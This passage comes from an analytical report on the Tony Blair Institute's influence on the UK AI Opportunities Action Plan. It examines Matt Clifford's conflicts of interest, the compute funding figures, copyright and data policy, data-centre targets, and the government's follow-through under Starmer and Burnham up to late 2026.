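The funding gives TBI a motive to favour Oracle, but the plan shows little sign of favouring the company, which Clifford did not mention. He wanted several hardware suppliers for public supercomputers so that the state would not depend on one, and he asked for open-source code and systems that work together. Such measures tend to weaken large incumbent suppliers. Oracle and its competitors could still gain from a bigger market for data centres and linked public data.

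Further questions about money came in September 2026. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, reported that companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Uber belonged to a TBI network that charged from $25,000 a year and offered benefits including networking at party conferences. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption made the accusation quoted in the headline. TBI denied doing anything improper and said the fees covered the cost of events, like any other sponsorship. A source then claimed that one company had paid £500,000. When Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony’s minor tantrum*, asked the institute about this, it accused him of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" and refused to engage further. Neither article connects the network to the Action Plan.

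### Clifford's own investments

Clifford had financial interests of his own, which bear more directly on the plan because he wrote it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists about 40 companies in which he had invested directly. The department first published the list on 10 October 2024, five weeks after his review formally ended.

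The list left out most of Clifford's indirect interests. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found through a freedom of information request that Entrepreneur First, the investment company he co-owned, had stakes in 449 technology firms. With his personal holdings, the total came to almost 500. At least eight of Entrepreneur First's companies were involved in the Startup Coalition, which Clifford cited in the plan, and Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board.

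With that many investments, Clifford stood to gain from almost any policy that helped British technology start-ups, and several of the plan's recommendations would help them. His career also offers a simpler explanation for much of the plan than TBI's influence, because it gave him ample reason to want easier procurement, more compute and better visas.

Clifford also had a link to TBI's work because he owned shares in Faculty, which co-wrote the report cited in footnote 16. The footnote names only TBI. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, according to openDemocracy. However, the recommendation that cites the report is about civil servants' pay, and Faculty would not obviously profit from it.

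When Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on 13 January 2025, DSIT required him to make reasonable efforts to sell the shares, for no more than their value when he signed the agreement. He had sold them by 24 February. He also agreed to make no new investments in AI companies and to stay out of public procurement decisions. These conditions applied to the adviser's job, which began only when the plan was already public. Under his terms of reference for the review itself, officials were to help him identify and manage conflicts. George Havenhand of Spotlight on Corruption said that withholding hundreds of interests from the public raised "serious questions" about how well DSIT was managing conflicts. Neither DSIT nor Clifford had replied when Democracy for Sale published its findings.

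The issue returned in September 2026, when Clifford joined the American AI company Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. At first he intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called a "clear conflict of interest". Anthropic answered that he would recuse himself from matters involving the company, under an arrangement agreed with the agency and the business ministry (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Five days after taking the job, he announced that he would step down as the agency's chair (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). He said he did not want his new role to become a distraction, and that nobody had asked him to resign. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford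 joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026) argued that British start-ups would now be competing against the man who was supposed to champion them. Clifford took the job 20 months after the plan, so it is little evidence of why he wrote the plan as he did.

### The Treasury's advisers

By early 2026 the government was openly using TBI as an adviser on AI. On 25 February James Murray, then chief secretary to the Treasury, chaired the first meeting of a group set up to help departments use AI more widely. Civil Service World's *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* reported that the attendees were understood to include Gilbert from TBI, Paul Maltby from Faculty and Nicola Hodson from IBM. Maltby had contributed to the report that Clifford cited in footnote 16.

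Murray said the group would give the government "the hard truths on our approach to AI" and advise it on which investments to prioritise. The Treasury planned to combine the group's work with advice from academics and the wider public sector, and to use it to look for efficiencies before the next spending review. The group gave TBI a formal opportunity to influence spending on AI in public services, alongside two companies that sell AI systems.

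## What did the institute ask the government to do next, and was it done?

Blair and Hague ended their January 2025 article with three demands: "significant additional investment", funding without the usual Treasury business cases, and, most important to them, lasting support from the prime minister, who should back the plan whenever another department's priorities got in the way. They wrote that they knew from their own time in government that Whitehall easily spoils good strategies and that a prime minister's instructions can have no effect.

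The institute asked the government to act quickly and seriously, but did not ask for higher targets than Clifford's or name a sum of money. Whether the government did as it asked is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

### Money, and how much compute it buys

The government did find extra money, although in August 2024 the new Labour ministers had shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the Conservatives, including £800 million for an exascale machine in Edinburgh. By January 2026, ministers had committed £2 billion to expanding public compute 20-fold by 2030, according to *One Year On* (2026), the government's progress report on the plan. They had also promised up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, £240 million for the AI Security Institute and more than £100 million for the National Data Library. Edinburgh was to get a national supercomputer after all, with £750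 million of government money.

Some of this replaces what the same government had cancelled, and much of it will take years to spend. But £2 billion for compute is more than the Conservatives had promised, and it is fair to say the government met this demand.

It is harder to say whether the money buys enough. Public AI capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs in 2025, mostly because Isambard-AI in Bristol came fully into service that July. These figures measure calculations at the low precision that AI can tolerate, so they are not comparable with those for the exascale machines used in other science. The Conservatives had commissioned Isambard-AI in 2023, so it was not a result of the Action Plan. The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs, 20 times the capacity after Isambard-AI opened.

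Growing 20-fold in five years means growing about 1.8-fold a year. If the need for compute grows about 1,000-fold over the same period, as Clifford assumed, the share of it that public capacity meets will fall by 2030 to about a fiftieth of what it was at the start. Measured from the earlier figure of 2 exaFLOPs, the increase in capacity is 210-fold, or about 2.9-fold a year, which is still well below the fourfold a year he assumed for need.

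In 2023, TBI wanted a public resource big enough to match a leading company's training run. By July 2025 it had changed its mind. Its paper *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) concluded that Britain "cannot and should not try to compete" in training the most advanced models, and should concentrate on using AI widely. A modest AIRR fits that strategy much better than the old one.

### The case for and against business cases

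A business case for a large public project has five parts, which must show that the project is needed, that it offers better value than the alternatives (including doing very little), that suppliers can deliver it, that the department can afford it, and that someone can manage it. The department usually prepares the case three times for a big project, adding more detail each time, and the Treasury must approve projects above the department's spending limit.

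Blair and Hague called the process "poorly suited to assess investments in technology" but did not explain why. One possible reason is that a supercomputer's costs are known early, while its benefits depend on research that nobody has done yet. Another is that chips improve so fast that a specification can be out of date by the time officials approve it. Software teams also learn what they need by building and revising, which is awkward if they must describe the finished product in advance.

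The record of government technology projects supports the opposite view, and one of the worst examples is Blair's own. In 2002 his government launched the National Programme for IT, which was meant to give the NHS in England a single system of electronic patient records. It had a lot of money, quickly signed contracts and strong support from Downing Street, roughly what the 2025 article asked for. The coalition government began dismantling it in 2011, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later put the cost at almost £10 billion. Business cases did not prevent this, but the failure is a poor argument for weaker scrutiny. Business cases also require officials to compare suppliers and alternatives, which matters when companies that sell AI are advising on its use.

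The Treasury has not made the change that Blair and Hague wanted. In June 2025 it published a review of the Green Book, its manual for judging spending proposals, and promised shorter guidance and less reliance on a single ratio of benefits to costs. But it kept business cases, and there is no public sign of an exemption for AI. Clifford's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method was arguably better than an exemption, because it keeps the heaviest scrutiny for the projects that could waste the most money.

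The complaint was still being made in 2026, when *The Scaling State*, a report from the think tank Re:State, observed that government publishes digital strategies "like clockwork" but struggles to turn them into results. The report looked at funding and procurement as well as accountability.

### Copyright and data

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) soon made more specific requests about AI training data. In early 2025 the government was consulting on a copyright exception that would let AI developers copy published works for training unless the owner had opted out. TBI called this "sound policy" that would bring Britain broadly into line with the EU. It also opposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have made developers disclose what they had trained on.

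TBI argued that the detailed disclosure required by the amendments might force companies to reveal trade secrets. It said the cost of complying would fall hardest on start-ups and academics, because large companies can afford it. The rules would also have covered models trained abroad, so TBI argued that they risked accidentally banning products such as ChatGPT. It also thought that Britain would struggle to enforce strict copyright rules without straining relations with the United States.

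The institute accepted that developers should have some duty of transparency, and compared this to listing the ingredients in food. It thought governments could do more for artists through skills, infrastructure and new business models than through stricter copyright.

Many artists opposed the exception, and in February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, put their names to an album of near-silent recordings in protest. They mainly objected that an opt-out leaves creators to police the use of their own work, which is close to impossible for a songwriter or illustrator whose work has been copied all over the internet. Creators also can't easily tell whether a developer has respected an opt-out unless the developer says what it used. This is the weak point in TBI's position, because TBI was resisting the transparency rules then on offer without proposing detailed ones of its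 own.

The result was mixed for TBI. The House of Lords repeatedly voted for disclosure rules, but the Commons removed them each time, and the bill became law in June 2025 without them. TBI wanted this outcome, but ministers had opposed the amendments anyway. By early 2026, the government had stopped describing the copyright opt-out as its preferred option, which was a setback for TBI.

TBI had more success with public data. The government funded the National Data Library and, with the Wellcome Trust, committed up to £600 million to a Health Data Research Service. The service is a single point of access to large NHS datasets and closely resembles the "single front door" TBI had proposed in 2024. Progress has been slower than the funding suggests. The service appointed its chief executive only in January 2026, and by then the National Data Library had published guidance on preparing datasets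 for AI and launched its first open call for proposals. In a 2026 commentary listed on its *Shaping policy & debate* page, TBI was still warning that AI would not transform government unless ministers prioritised data governance.

### Electricity, planning and the July 2025 paper

*Sovereignty, Security, Scale* was TBI's most detailed follow-up to the plan. It called the government's first steps important but "not enough" and argued that Britain was an unattractive place to build data centres. Industrial electricity cost four times as much as in the United States and 46 per cent more than the median for the International Energy Agency's members. Connecting to the grid could take a decade, and projects totalling 771 gigawatts (GW) were waiting. That total is a little misleading because, as TBI acknowledged, the queue had long included "zombie" projects that were never likely to be built.

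DSIT's Compute Roadmap, published earlier that month, set a target of at least 6GW of AI-ready data centres by 2030. TBI estimated that the UK had about 1.8GW of data centre capacity, much of it unsuitable for AI, and thought the country would probably miss the target at the current pace. It also found that the body responsible for planning the electricity system expected much lower demand from data centres than DSIT did.

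TBI preferred to aim for 3 to 5GW within a decade, which was a lower target than the government's, with a later deadline. As in January, it asked ministers to make their target achievable and not to raise it.

The institute argued that reaching 5GW by 2030 would keep Britain's share of the world's AI computing power at about 3 per cent, and that missing this target could reduce it to less than 1 per cent. The lower figure looks too low. The institute cited forecasts by Goldman Sachs and McKinsey of roughly 122GW and 150GW of data centres worldwide by 2030. Even if Britain built nothing more, its existing 1.8GW would be between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent of those totals. The lower figure makes sense only if it excludes British data centres that cannot run AI well, but then the 3 per cent figure should exclude them too.

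The paper is most useful in explaining why delivery was slow. DSIT had the ambition, but the energy and housing departments had most of the powers, and they had other priorities. TBI therefore wanted a delivery group inside DSIT that reported directly to the prime minister and could clear planning and grid delays within six to 12 months. The government has since taken several steps similar to those TBI requested.

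| TBI's request in July 2025 | What the government did by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A delivery group for AI infrastructure, reporting to the prime minister | An AI Taskforce at the centre of government, covering AI strategy in general |
| A central authority for AI Growth Zones | A Delivery Unit to arrange power, planning and customers for the zones |
| Growth Zones in clusters, for example between Slough and Cardiff | Five zones across Great Britain, two of them in Wales |
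| An electricity system that attracts data centres | Changes to energy access, and discounts for zones in Scotland and north-east England |
| Access to compute for researchers and start-ups | Free use of the AIRR, and some compute allocated by the Sovereign AI Unit |

The government put private investment in the five zones at £28.2 billion and the new jobs at more than 15,000, but these are mostly promises. *One Year On* listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery", which TBI had worried about, among the work still to do.

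### Had the government met 38 of the 50 actions?

According to the January 2026 report, the government had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions, an impressive number for one year. But ministers counted an action as met if they had kept their own commitment on that recommendation. Many of those commitments, made a year earlier, were to explore an idea or publish a plan, which a department can do without changing much outside Whitehall.

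Results in public services varied widely. AI was helping to read a third of NHS chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans. Minute, a government tool that writes up meetings, was supporting 1,000 officials across 22 local authorities, or about 45 in each. Other projects, such as AI tutoring in schools and a tool to speed up planning decisions, had reached only announced trials or a tender. This is unsurprising after twelve months, but it is far from the savings of £10 billion a year by the end of the parliament that TBI had forecast and repeated in its July paper.

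The count also excludes promises that were not among the 50 recommendations, such as the consultation on a law for the most powerful AI models. *One Year On* reported that the AI Security Institute had grown to more than 100 researchers and tested 30 advanced models, but did not mention legislation.

TBI did not share the government's satisfaction. In a press release the same month, it argued that Britain's model of government could no longer deliver and needed a new theory of reform (Tony Blair Institute, 2026). David Blunkett and John Reid, both former members of Blair's cabinet, wrote in the foreword to the accompanying paper that "rapid, visible, durable progress is absent". They meant public services as a whole, not the Action Plan, but AI was central to the paper's proposed reforms.

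### A new prime minister

Starmer gave the plan the kind of public support Blair and Hague had asked for. He launched it himself, and a year later he wrote a foreword to the progress report promising to go "further and faster". But in May 2026 Blair published a 5,700-word attack on the government, accusing Labour of an "almost infinite capacity for self-delusion" (Kenyon, 2026, *Tony Blair’s encyclical for Keir Starmer*). Starmer replied in *Tony Blair might not like my plan, but he's wrong* that he agreed with much of the essay and that Blair was usually worth listening to on politics. The argument was about Labour's whole direction, and Starmer had little time to act on the advice.

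Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. Burnham's priorities were the cost of living, moving power to the regions and social care. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, contrasted these with Starmer's emphasis on growth through AI. Burnham scrapped the government's digital ID scheme, an idea TBI had promoted for years, and broke up DSIT.

The reorganisation formally moved responsibility for AI closer to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put the new AI Taskforce in an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. TBI had wanted an "AI Mission Control" in Number 10 since 2024, and the new arrangement resembled one, although the prime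 minister who introduced it seemed less interested in AI than his predecessor.

The break-up also caused disruption. Within days, an urgent question in the House of Lords put ministers under pressure to explain what would happen to funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Blair and Hague had feared this sort of delay, though they had expected departments resisting Downing Street, rather than Downing Street itself, to cause it.

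TBI published two more papers on 21 September, during a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down. One, on how to build an AI-enabled state, called for a stronger centre of government to drive the use of technology across the rest of government. The other called for a much larger system of independent testing for AI products. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, quoted Blair's view that governments could not "protect themselves from AI by ignoring it". The call for testing restored some of the concern with safety missing from the January 2025 article, but it was milder than the 2023 programme because TBI now presented testing largely as a way to give people the confidence to use AI.

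Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, gave the bluntest assessment of the government's commitment after she had left office. Kendall (2026) wrote in *Prepare or decline* on 30 November that Britain would succeed with AI only if it was a top priority for government, and added, "This has not been the case so far." Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* that she had left the government on 20 July, the day of Burnham's reshuffle.

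Kendall's "so far" could mean Burnham's four months or Labour's whole time in office. If she meant the latter, she was also criticising her own ten months in charge, which is hard to reconcile with her January foreword announcing that three-quarters of the plan was done. Having lost her department, she also had reasons to think the new arrangements were worse. But she was well placed to know how much attention AI got in cabinet, and her remedies were close to TBI's. She wanted much more money for British AI companies, an AI minister in every department, and a target for the state to buy more British technology. She praised the £500 million Sovereign AI fund and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, then pointed out that the chancellor had just found £6 billion for shipbuilding.

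Burnham was paying more attention to AI by that point. He had once said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI, according to Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, but he had since appointed one. On the day Kendall's post appeared, the government published his letter to the committee of senior MPs that questions prime ministers (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably used AI tools, he called for global action and set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. He did not commit to new laws. Three of the four principles are about safety, but Blair and Hague had given a different reason for wanting a prime minister's attention.
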